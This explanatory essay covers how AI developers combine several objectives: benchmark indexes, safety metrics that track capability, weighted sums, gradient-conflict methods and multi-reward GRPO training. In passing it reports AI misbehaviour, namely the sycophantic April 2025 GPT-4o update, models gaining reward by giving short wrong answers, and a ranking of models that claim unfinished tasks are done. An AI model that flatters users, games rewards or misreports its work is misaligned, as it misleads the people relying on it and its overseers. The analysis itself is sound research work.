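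This could not have happened if A had beaten B on all five tests. But if tests always ranked models in the same order, one test would be enough. Varied tests are useful because they rank models differently, and the more their rankings differ, the more an irrelevant model can change the overall order. Making an index more diverse therefore makes it less stable. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that there is no perfect way to combine rankings.

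Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, but it gives more weight to tests on which scores vary widely. Many people would correct for that by rescaling each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, but then the instability returns. If a new model scores far below the others on one test, it stretches that test's scale, which shrinks the gap between A and B there and reduces the test's influence on their order.

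Removing a model can have the same effect. Singh and colleagues simulated an Arena-style ranking of four models on two types of task, with the mix shifting from the first type to the second. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the final order of all four changed. The withdrawn model's score still depended on the old mix of tasks, which distorted the others' scores. On the real Arena, they counted 205 models that the operators had, without announcing it, almost entirely stopped showing to visitors.

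Arena's overall score is a composite too, because it covers everything from poetry to programming. Its weights depend on what visitors happen to ask rather than on a committee's decision. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. This nearly doubled the weight on those languages, so a model could have moved up or down the ranking without getting better or worse at anything.

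A bigger set of tests also can't correct an error that all the tests share, just as an ensemble of reward models can't correct a shared bias. Epoch AI's composite index, the ECI, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and some forecasters use it to estimate the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Naam compared such estimates with companies' internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the forecasters' extrapolation. But work inside a company is messier than a typical benchmark task, and adding more tidy tasks to an index won't improve its predictions of performance on messy ones.

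### When a safety score measures capability

A developer who worries about chasing capability alone might add a safety benchmark and give both scores equal weight. This only balances the two objectives if the safety benchmark measures something different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "safety" score is really 90% general capability and 10% safety. The total is then

0.5 × capability + 0.5 × (0.9 × capability + 0.1 × safety) = 0.95 × capability + 0.05 × safety

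The developer believes the weights are equal, but a point of capability counts 19 times as much as a point of safety. A company could raise both scores by training a larger model, then report progress on safety without having done any safety work.

*Safetywashing* (2024), named for this possibility, combined models' results on capability benchmarks into a single score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability and with the computing power used in training.

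| Relationship with general capability | Areas of safety research |
|---|---|
| High correlation | Alignment, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check), truthfulness, resistance to a fixed set of attacks |
| Low correlation | Bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to attacks that adapt to the model |
| Negative correlation | Sycophancy, weaponisation risk |

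A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Truthful answers, for example, are valuable even if more capable models give them without any extra work by developers. But a developer who wants to know whether a safety technique works needs to compare models of similar capability, because otherwise the general improvement hides the technique's effect. The correlations may also depend on which models are compared. In a group that ranges from very weak to very strong, capability will largely determine almost any score, while among the top few models other differences are easier to see.

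A second metric adds the most in the areas in the bottom two rows. Weaponisation risk is the clearest case, since a more capable model will tend to know more that could help someone build a weapon. The two objectives conflict there, so a developer who tracked only capability would make the problem worse without noticing.

In October 2026 Arena introduced an alignment ranking that covers doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished tasks that aren't done. IT之家 reports that in the preliminary results several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Fable belongs to one of the most capable families of models available, so the ranking does not seem to measure only capability, though a single list of positions is weak evidence. Now that the ranking is public, developers also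 have a reason to tune their models for it.

### What is easy to check and what is not

Almost all these benchmarks use tasks with answers that are quick to check. Developers also train models on such tasks, because reinforcement learning works best when success is clear. As a result, AI probably improves fastest at whatever is easiest to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced.

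METR has found a similar difference, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rates each task by how long it takes a person, and its original chart showed that the length of the tasks the best models could complete was doubling every four months. The update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

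These results show that AI is behind on open-ended work, but it could still be improving there just as fast. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being behind with improving slowly. He finds rapid progress almost everywhere, including on a benchmark of philosophical reasoning, and puts the harder-to-check tasks only a couple of years behind. He acknowledges that a few skills, such as research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average.

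Todd and Kapoor's group could be describing the same trend. Suppose models are two years further behind on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, and the length of task they can manage doubles every four months for both kinds. Two years is six doublings, so models can manage checkable tasks 64 times as long as open-ended ones. If the longest tasks they can manage today take 64 hours and one hour, in four months they will take 128 hours and two hours. The gap will have doubled from 63 hours to 126, but the delay will still be two years. To tell a fixed delay from a growing one, researchers need to give successive models the same open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly.

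## Weighted sums: what weights can and cannot balance

A developer with a good metric for each objective still has to combine them, usually in a weighted sum. A small example shows how every choice of weights can fail to select a good option.

Suppose a developer has scored three versions of an assistant from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and safety.

| Option | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
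| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

No version dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, and B is the balanced choice. Let w be the weight on helpfulness, which leaves 1 − w for safety. The totals are:

- A: 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w
- B: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5
- C: 1w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

B beats or ties with A only if w is at most 4/9, and with C only if w is at least 5/9. No value of w meets both conditions, so B never wins. If the developer starts with most of the weight on helpfulness and gradually moves it to safety, the winner switches straight from A to C when the weights are equal, where A and C both score 5.5 and B scores 5.

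On a graph with helpfulness along the bottom and safety up the side, a straight line from A to C passes through (5.5, 5.5), and B sits just below it. Options with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, so choosing the highest total is like sliding a ruler outwards at a fixed angle until it reaches the last option. Whatever the angle, the ruler passes B before it reaches at least one of A and C, so B never has the highest total.

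A front with a dent is called *non-convex*. A weighted sum can reach only the convex part of a front, a classical result for which *GaussianPSL* (2025) cites a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis, among other works. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with three decision policies on the front, where weighted sums find the two outer policies but never the middle one.

If B scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie beyond the line and win for any w between 4/9 and 5/9. But the developer could still miss B, because small, equal steps in the weights can produce large jumps in the result. Of the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, C would win at five, A at five and B only at 0.5.

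Weights can also be applied to shortfalls, as in the weighted Tchebycheff method. It measures how far each option falls short of the best available score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and chooses the option whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. The best available score here is 10 on both objectives. A falls 9 short on safety, C falls 9 short on helpfulness, and B falls 5 short on both. B wins for any w between about 0.36 and 0.64, including equal weights.

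In theory, the Tchebycheff method can reach every point on the front, including those in the dented areas. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested 11 weight settings on a reinforcement-learning problem with a non-convex front. The weighted sum missed the dented areas, while the Tchebycheff method found several points there but left gaps. A third method, which learns a set of undominated options instead of ranking them by one total, found most of the front.

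Many real problems have no dent large enough to matter. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searched for better agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. On one benchmark, the front held only two harnesses in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), an experiment on reducing bias, a weighted sum produced much the same front as a method that can handle dents, although it took a more extensive search. If a slight change in the weights makes the result jump from one extreme to the other, as in the example, the developer's problem may have a dent.

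### Alternating between two extremes

The developer can also get a balanced result by mixing A and C. If the assistant answers half of all requests with A and half with C, its average scores are (5.5, 5.5), which beats B on both objectives. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) propose this as a general remedy, in which the developer trains two networks and chooses between them at random for each input. The average result lies on the straight line between the two networks' results, so mixing fills in any dent in the trade-off curve, and the developer needs the weighted sum only to find the two networks.

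This works when only the average or total matters. A company that wants to limit its annual electricity bill doesn't care whether every query uses a moderate amount or half use a lot and half use very little. But with safety, an overcautious answer to one person doesn't make up for a dangerous answer to another. If every answer needs at least 4 on both scores, B always passes and the alternating assistant never does.

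The same problem can arise from the order of a calculation. Suppose the value of an answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, because a helpful answer is worth little if it is dangerous. A and C are each worth 10 and B is worth 25, so alternating between A and C averages 10. But a developer who averages the scores before multiplying them gets 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 for alternating, and will wrongly prefer it to B. When each case has to be acceptable to the person it affects, the developer should calculate each case's value before averaging.

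### Why a weight does not measure importance

The effect of a weight depends on both its size and the numbers it multiplies, so a weight of 0.7 on safety does not necessarily make safety matter most, although people often read it that way.

A weight's effect depends on the units of its metric. If a developer records energy in milliwatt-hours instead of watt-hours and leaves the weight alone, energy counts a thousand times as much in the sum.

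The spread of each metric also affects the balance, as it does when an index averages raw benchmark scores. If usefulness ranges from 60 to 90 among the candidates and safety only from 95 to 97, an equally weighted total ranks them almost entirely by usefulness. Developers can rescale the metrics to have the same spread, which is called reward normalisation in training. The balance can also shift when developers add a metric, as happened with the thumbs-up reward in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

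Objectives also differ in difficulty. Some respond to a little extra weight, others hardly move, and occasionally more weight makes the result worse. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained a single model to translate English into French and Romanian, with about 41 million training examples for French and only 610,000 for Romanian. The weight on a language was its share of the training batches. A mix of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best results on new text for both languages. Someone who cared more about Romanian might have raised its share to half, but an equal mix was worse even for Romanian, because the model saw the same few Romanian examples too often and overfitted to them.

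Xin and colleagues also used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, to train a network that labels the objects in a picture and estimates how far away they are. Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures error, and the labelling loss was about ten times as large as the distance loss. With equal weights, labelling therefore makes up about ten-elevenths of the total loss. If the weights sum to 1, the two tasks contribute equally when labelling has a weight of about 0.09. Most of the best trade-offs on test images came from models with a labelling weight below 0.2.

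*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) used the same photographs and found that simply adding the losses did as well as more complicated methods, despite the imbalance. One possible reason for the disagreement is that its evaluation allowed a different saved version of the network for each metric, which makes the trade-off easier than for a developer who must release a single version.

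### Gradient conflict

Developers use weighted sums during training as well as to choose between finished models, and a different difficulty arises in training. At each training step, the computer calculates the *gradient* for each objective, a list of numbers it uses to find the small change to the model's parameters that would improve that objective fastest. Gradient conflict occurs when the step that improves one objective worsens another.

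Take a model with just two parameters. Suppose that helpfulness improves fastest in the direction h = (4, 0) and safety improves fastest in the direction s = (−1, 1). To find out whether they conflict, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. This is the dot product:

h · s = (4 × −1) + (0 × 1) = −4

Two directions conflict when their dot product is negative. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses the same definition. The dot product of a step with h or s approximates the step's effect on helpfulness or safety, respectively. If the developer adds the two directions, the step is (3, 1). Its effect is 12 on helpfulness and −2 on safety, so safety gets worse even though the sum included it.

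PCGrad, one of the best-known remedies, removes the part of each direction that works against the other:

- from h it subtracts (h · s / s · s) × s, which leaves (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2)
- from s it subtracts (s · h / h · h) × h, which leaves (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1)

The new step is their sum, (2, 3), which improves both objectives. But a plain weighted sum with three times as much weight on safety also improves both.

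| Method | Step | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | (1, 3) | +4 | +2 |

The PCGrad step is itself a weighted sum, 1.25h + 3s. Kurin and colleagues proved that PCGrad is, in general, equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. With more than two objectives, the weights are partly random because PCGrad removes the conflicts in a random order.

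Other methods choose the step differently. MGDA takes a step that improves every objective and stops when there isn't one. CAGrad stays near the average direction, or a weighted one in some versions, and takes the step there that makes the smallest gain across objectives as large as possible.

None of these methods can help when the two directions are exactly opposite, because any step that improves one objective worsens the other. PCGrad can also stop too early in that case. If h were (4, 0) and s were (−1, 0), it would reduce both to zero and make no update, although a step to the right would improve helpfulness far more than it reduced safety.

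Adjusting conflicting gradients also doesn't necessarily change the target of training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier method that adjusts the gradients but still optimises a weighted sum. If the weighted sum undervalues the balanced option, training may run more smoothly but still reach the wrong option.

### Tests against tuned weights

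Papers that introduced these methods usually reported better results than a weighted sum. In 2022 two teams independently tested whether this held when the weighted sum was set up as carefully as the newer methods.

Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest weighted sum, which gives every loss a weight of 1. They added standard techniques that stop a network from memorising its training data, and ran it on three sets of images and on simulated robot tasks. No specialised method consistently did better, and some sometimes took much longer to run. On CelebA, where the network has to recognise 40 attributes in celebrity photographs, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. With 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or a third method.

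The specialised methods may have helped in earlier work by reducing overfitting. Without the standard precautions against overfitting, the plain sum quickly drove the training loss for each CelebA attribute towards its lowest possible value. So the attributes hardly competed during training, and the difficulty was doing well on new photographs. Stopping training earlier was enough for the plain sum to match the specialised methods.

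Xin and colleagues at Google tuned the weights as well. For each pair of languages they trained 54 models, combining nine mixes of the two languages with six learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They kept the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. With French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method fell on the front that the fixed weights had already traced. Most of the methods that adjust their weights during training barely changed them.

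The specialised methods cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that the extra computing time was better used to train a larger model with ordinary fixed weights. A model with four times as many layers ran at about 5.5 steps per second and improved results on both languages.

They attribute the earlier claims to weak baselines. Researchers often try only three widely spaced learning rates, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues simulated this with different starting values, and the choice of values caused six to seven times as much variation as changing only the random seed. So a team can get consistent results over many runs and still mistake the effect of a badly chosen learning rate for the benefit of a new method. Published error rates for the plain weighted sum on CelebA ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%, a wider gap than the differences between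 methods in Xin and colleagues' own tests.

Neither team ruled out exceptions. Kurin and colleagues said the plain sum might do worse in some settings, and Hu and colleagues later found such a setting.

### When the model is too small for its tasks

Hu and colleagues studied a simple network in which several tasks share one layer, and worked out exactly when weights can reach the whole front. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can achieve its best performance on every task at once. The front is then a single point, and any positive weights will reach it.

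With fewer units, the tasks compete. Hu and colleagues solved the two extreme cases, a layer with one unit and a layer with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both, the possible results form several curved surfaces, and some of the most balanced results lie where these surfaces meet, in valleys like the dent that held B.

For a single unit, weights can reach the whole front only if reversing the sign of some tasks' ideal predictions, where needed, can leave no two tasks negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, because reversing one turns a negative correlation positive. It is impossible with three tasks that are all negatively correlated with each other. Reversing one task fixes two of the correlations but leaves the third negative, and reversing another as well only changes which correlation is negative. If the tasks are random, the chance of meeting the condition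 shrinks very fast as their number grows.

The team tested this on data from robot arms, where a network with one shared unit had to predict three different forces. They trained it with 100,000 random sets of weights. The resulting networks tended to predict one or two of the forces well and the rest poorly, and a large area in the middle of the front stayed empty. MGDA and a faster variant both found balanced solutions in that area.

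Differences in model capacity may explain most of the apparent contradiction with the 2022 comparisons. On CelebA, the network had enough capacity to fit all 40 attributes, which resembles the case where the front is a single point. In the translation experiments, languages did compete, but only two at a time. Hu and colleagues made three tasks share one unit. They don't dispute Xin and colleagues' results, and their proofs cover only simple linear networks, so the proofs don't establish whether a large language model has such valleys. They do suggest that weights are less trustworthy when the model is small for what it has to do, and when three or more objectives conflict.

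### New claims for language models

Later work has also reported gains from handling conflict. In robot control, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) found an average improvement of 9.5% over a standard method that adds up the rewards. The gains were larger on tasks with a lot of conflict, and there was little difference on a quadcopter task with hardly any, as one would expect if the gains came from handling conflict.

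*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that needs little computation, and reports that it consistently beats a fixed weighted sum. With GPT-2, a small and old model, PAMA scored higher on both objectives, which were to write positive film reviews and to write long ones. The result is less convincing for the larger Llama 2 model, where the objectives were harmless answers and long ones.

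| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA variant | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

PAMA gave the most harmless answers and also the shortest. None of the three methods dominates another, so they could be different points on the same front, as Xin and colleagues found with translation. A weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have reached PAMA's result, but He and Maghsudi don't give the weights they used or report trying others. They also ran the larger models with only one random seed.

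Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, made a more careful comparison. Their method, RACO, trains a model directly on people's comparisons of answers. It uses a version of CAGrad with a cap that stops the correction from favouring an objective beyond the weight the user gave it. One test was to write summaries that were both good and short. These aims clearly conflict, since people preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 training examples.

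The team tried five sets of weights for each method. On both the Qwen and Llama models, RACO's front lay outside those of a plain weighted sum and another recent method, so it offered better trade-offs. When the weights were unequal, those two methods tended to improve the favoured objective and worsen the other, while RACO improved both.

A second test balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, and GPT-5.1 judged the results under instructions to put harmlessness first. With equal weights, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. It won fewer than half in three of the eight match-ups.

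Chen and colleagues tuned the baselines' weights over five values. They also adjusted the strength of RACO's correction for each family of models, settling on values from 0.4 to 0.8, but they report no similar search over the baselines' learning rate or other settings. Except where they say otherwise, they used the default settings of a standard software package. Small changes to the correction strength made little difference in one test, which is reassuring, but a poor learning rate for the baseline is the kind of flaw that misled earlier researchers.

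Another reason for caution is Chen and colleagues' proof that RACO settles at a point where the slope of the ordinary weighted loss is also zero, so it still works towards the weighted sum's target. In a small worked example, they gave one objective a weight of 0.95 and the other 0.05. After one step, RACO had a lower weighted loss than plain training, 0.39 against 0.42. After 100 steps, plain training had the lower loss, 0.20 against 0.22. RACO had reached a different trade-off rather than a better one, doing better on the neglected objective and worse on the favoured one.

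A fair test would give each method the same computing budget, which its users could put towards more sets of weights, more learning rates or a larger model. The specialised methods could still have an advantage, because the number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives and 1,001 ways to divide it among five. Trying six learning rates with each of those 1,001 would take about 6,000 training runs, which no developer could afford for a large model. According to *AutoScale* (2025), fixed weights often match the more complex methods, and the main unsolved problem is the amount of computing needed to find them. Its method tries to find good weights within a single run. A method that reliably gave a decent balance on the first attempt would be useful even if a perfectly tuned weighted sum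 could match it.

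## Training one model on several rewards

Training a language model on several rewards can give a bad result even when the developer has chosen good weights. The training algorithm rescales the rewards, which can lose information and even cancel a weight. Some rewards are also much easier to raise than others, and each reward a developer adds reduces the influence of the others.

### How adding up rewards loses information

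Many developers train language models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 4 or 16, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them up and calculate the advantage from the total.

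*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, shows that normalising the total reward can lose information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are the same. The model therefore gets no stronger a signal from an answer that earned both rewards than from one that earned only one.

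Their remedy, which they call GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)/sd₂ + …

Each mean and standard deviation is calculated within the group, and a reward contributes zero if all the answers tie on it. With totals of 0 and 1, the answers differ on only one reward, and the advantages are still −0.707 and 0.707. With totals of 0 and 2, they differ on both, and the advantages double to −1.414 and 1.414. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that adding rewards doesn't make the training steps bigger.

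*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that once rewards are summed, the training signal depends only on the totals and not on how each answer earned its total. Normalising the rewards separately usually preserves this information, but not always. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that each total 1, two by earning the first reward and one by earning the second. GRPO gives no training signal for this group. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, and it does for each reward, but with equal weights these cancel out. The first two answers get 0.577 − 0.577 and the third gets −1.155 + 1.155. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would also break it under GRPO.

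Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for making the right call and another for following the required format. They ran each method five times. With 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8% under GDPO and 30.2% under GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%. With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. They also tried omitting the division by the standard deviation, which is enough to distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained that way never learned the format.

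GDPO also helps when rewards have very different scales. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on a yes-or-no checklist of whether the picture matched the request and a score for how much people would like it. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. GDPO improved both, and it raised the checklist results more than training on the checklist alone did.

### When the easier reward wins

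Liu and colleagues' maths experiments are a harder test because the two rewards compete. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The team trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems and tested them on several exams. The hardest was AIME, an American competition for school students. The table gives accuracy on AIME, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

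| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. But every model was less accurate than before training, by up to 9.1 points with GRPO and 6.8 with GDPO. Accuracy often rose on easier exams, in one case from 62.0% to 69.0% for the smallest model with GDPO.

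The differences between the methods are less certain in maths than in the tool-calling test. AIME has 30 problems a year and the models answered each 16 times, so the 2.3-point gap for the Qwen model is about 11 answers out of 480. Liu and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs for maths.

The smallest model's training curves show that, under both GRPO and GDPO, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. Shortening an answer is easier than getting it right. With GDPO, the model then regained the lost correctness and kept improving, whereas with GRPO its correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps and its longest answers got longer.

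Liu and colleagues tried giving length less weight when training the 7-billion-parameter model. Halving the weight barely changed the share of AIME answers that were too long, which rose from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points with GRPO and 0.7 points with GDPO. Cutting the weight to a quarter clearly raised the share of long answers, to 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO.

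GRPO can cancel a reward's weight completely. Suppose the model writes two wrong answers to a problem, and one is short. If the reward for being short has a weight of 1, the totals are 1 and 0; if the weight is 0.25, they are 0.25 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both pairs into 0.707 and −0.707. So on problems where the model never succeeds, the weight makes no difference and the model learns only to write shorter answers. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this cancellation in AI agents trained with an extra reward at each step. Training collapsed at every weight tested, over a tenfold range.

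GDPO avoids this problem by applying the weights after normalising each reward, but a short wrong answer still receives some reward. Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward itself, giving the length reward only if the answer was correct. This is called a *conditioned reward*.

| Answer | Simple sum | Length weight halved | Length paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
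| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the rewards are simply added, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one. The conditioned reward gives a short wrong answer nothing, so the model can't gain reward by giving up on a problem quickly.

With this reward and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% on AIME, 2.3 points higher than before training. With GRPO it reached 53.3%. Changing the reward weights also began to have the effect a developer would expect. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of long answers from 12.3% to 32.8% with GDPO and from 29.2% to 51.2% with GRPO. At the lower weight, GRPO's accuracy was 56.8%, within a point of GDPO's, so much of the improvement came from redefining the reward rather than from the new algorithm.

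The drawback was longer answers. With GDPO and equal weights, 12.3% of AIME answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 0.2% under the simple sum. This is partly due to the reward's design, because a model earns no reward for being brief on a problem it can't solve. The extra length could be a real cost for a company that pays for every token.

Developers can't always predict which reward a model will learn more easily. In a tool-calling experiment in *SAW* (2026), the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing, although one might expect a model to learn the format before it learns to call the right tool. *SAW* therefore proposes changing the reward weights during training.

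### The limits of normalising each reward

When nearly every answer earns a reward, that reward's standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the rare failure a very large penalty. A reward the model almost always earns can therefore outweigh one it is still learning to earn.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers. Eight are correct and fifteen are short enough, and the one that is too long is correct. GDPO gives that answer 0.97 for being correct and −3.75 for its length. The table compares it with a short but wrong answer, before any rescaling across the batch.

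| Method | Correct but too long | Wrong but short |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| GDPO | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| GDPO with a discount for nearly mastered rewards | 0.25 | −0.47 |
| Ranks instead of standard deviations | −0.47 | −0.47 |

GRPO treats the two answers the same. GDPO distinguishes between them, but it pushes the model away from the correct answer almost four times as strongly as from the wrong one.

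The discount comes from *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They multiply each weight by the share of the reward that the model has yet to gain. Here that share is 1/16 for length and 1/2 for correctness, if the rest of the batch looks like this group. In maths tests with two or three rewards, this improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though they trained each version only once. The method relies on the model being able to raise a low score. If a faulty grader rejects half of all good answers, its reward will always appear to have room for improvement, so it will keep a large share of the weight.

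Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) use ranks in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*. They train AI agents to talk with simulated dementia patients, and on some rewards most answers in a group tie at zero. One good answer then raises the mean and gives all the others a negative advantage. With ranks, an outlier can gain or lose at most 1 on any reward. In the example above, using ranks only restores the tie.

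Other teams have found smaller gains from GDPO than its inventors did. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report average gains over GRPO of 0.6 and 2.0 points for two models that turn questions into database queries. The gains on following detailed instructions were only 0.1 and 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. When they combined GDPO with *SAW*'s changing weights on the database task, accuracy fell by 1.4 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.7 for the larger one.

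*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used seven rewards to train models to write programs, including rewards for valid syntax, speed and similarity to a reference solution. GDPO and GRPO scored almost the same for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. Both teams were promoting their own methods, so they had no reason to show GDPO at its best. The same applies to Liu and colleagues' results for GRPO.

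More worryingly, the largest model in the same experiment did no better overall after training on the seven rewards with GRPO. It solved an average of 47.6% of problems across four sets before training and 47.3% after. It improved on three sets but fell from 78.7% to 73.8% on the fourth. Passing all the tests, which a programmer would care about most, carried only 40% of the total weight.

Zhai and colleagues identify another weakness in GRPO and GDPO. Both give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a database query is perfect except that it has "at least 30" instead of "more than 30", both methods reward or penalise the correct tokens as much as the wrong ones. Their method runs the model over its answer again, with and without the information that a checker used, such as the reference query. It then gives that checker's reward more weight on the tokens where the model's predictions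 change most. This added another 1.3 and 1.6 points over GDPO on the database task.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, reports four attempts to normalise rewards separately, the first with five rewards. None of the attempts beat a simpler baseline. One run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these results are weak evidence against the method. But the book concludes that the extra rewards had weakened the signal for correctness, and it recommends giving those rewards only when the answer is correct, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

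### Dilution and the GPT-4o update

Dilution can happen even if nobody reduces the weight of the main reward. If a developer has one reward with a weight of 1 and adds four more with the same weight, the first one's share of the total weight falls from 100% to 20%.

Testing each added reward separately may not reveal that together they outweigh the main one. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one. Two new rewards score the flattering answer higher, one by 0.6 points and the other by 0.5. The frank answer still wins if either new reward is added alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.1 points if both are added.

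Something like this may explain why the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic. Several changes had each looked good alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI had by then released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small training adjustments independently and then combined them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data.

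OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding the reward based on users' ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery. It also found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks were poorly suited to finding this. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff used the tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. Researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but neither had led to a test that a new version had to pass.

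OpenAI decided to launch despite expert testers' doubts, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The testers had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Two days after the rollout finished, the company could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Restoring the previous version of the model then took about 24 hours.

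OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

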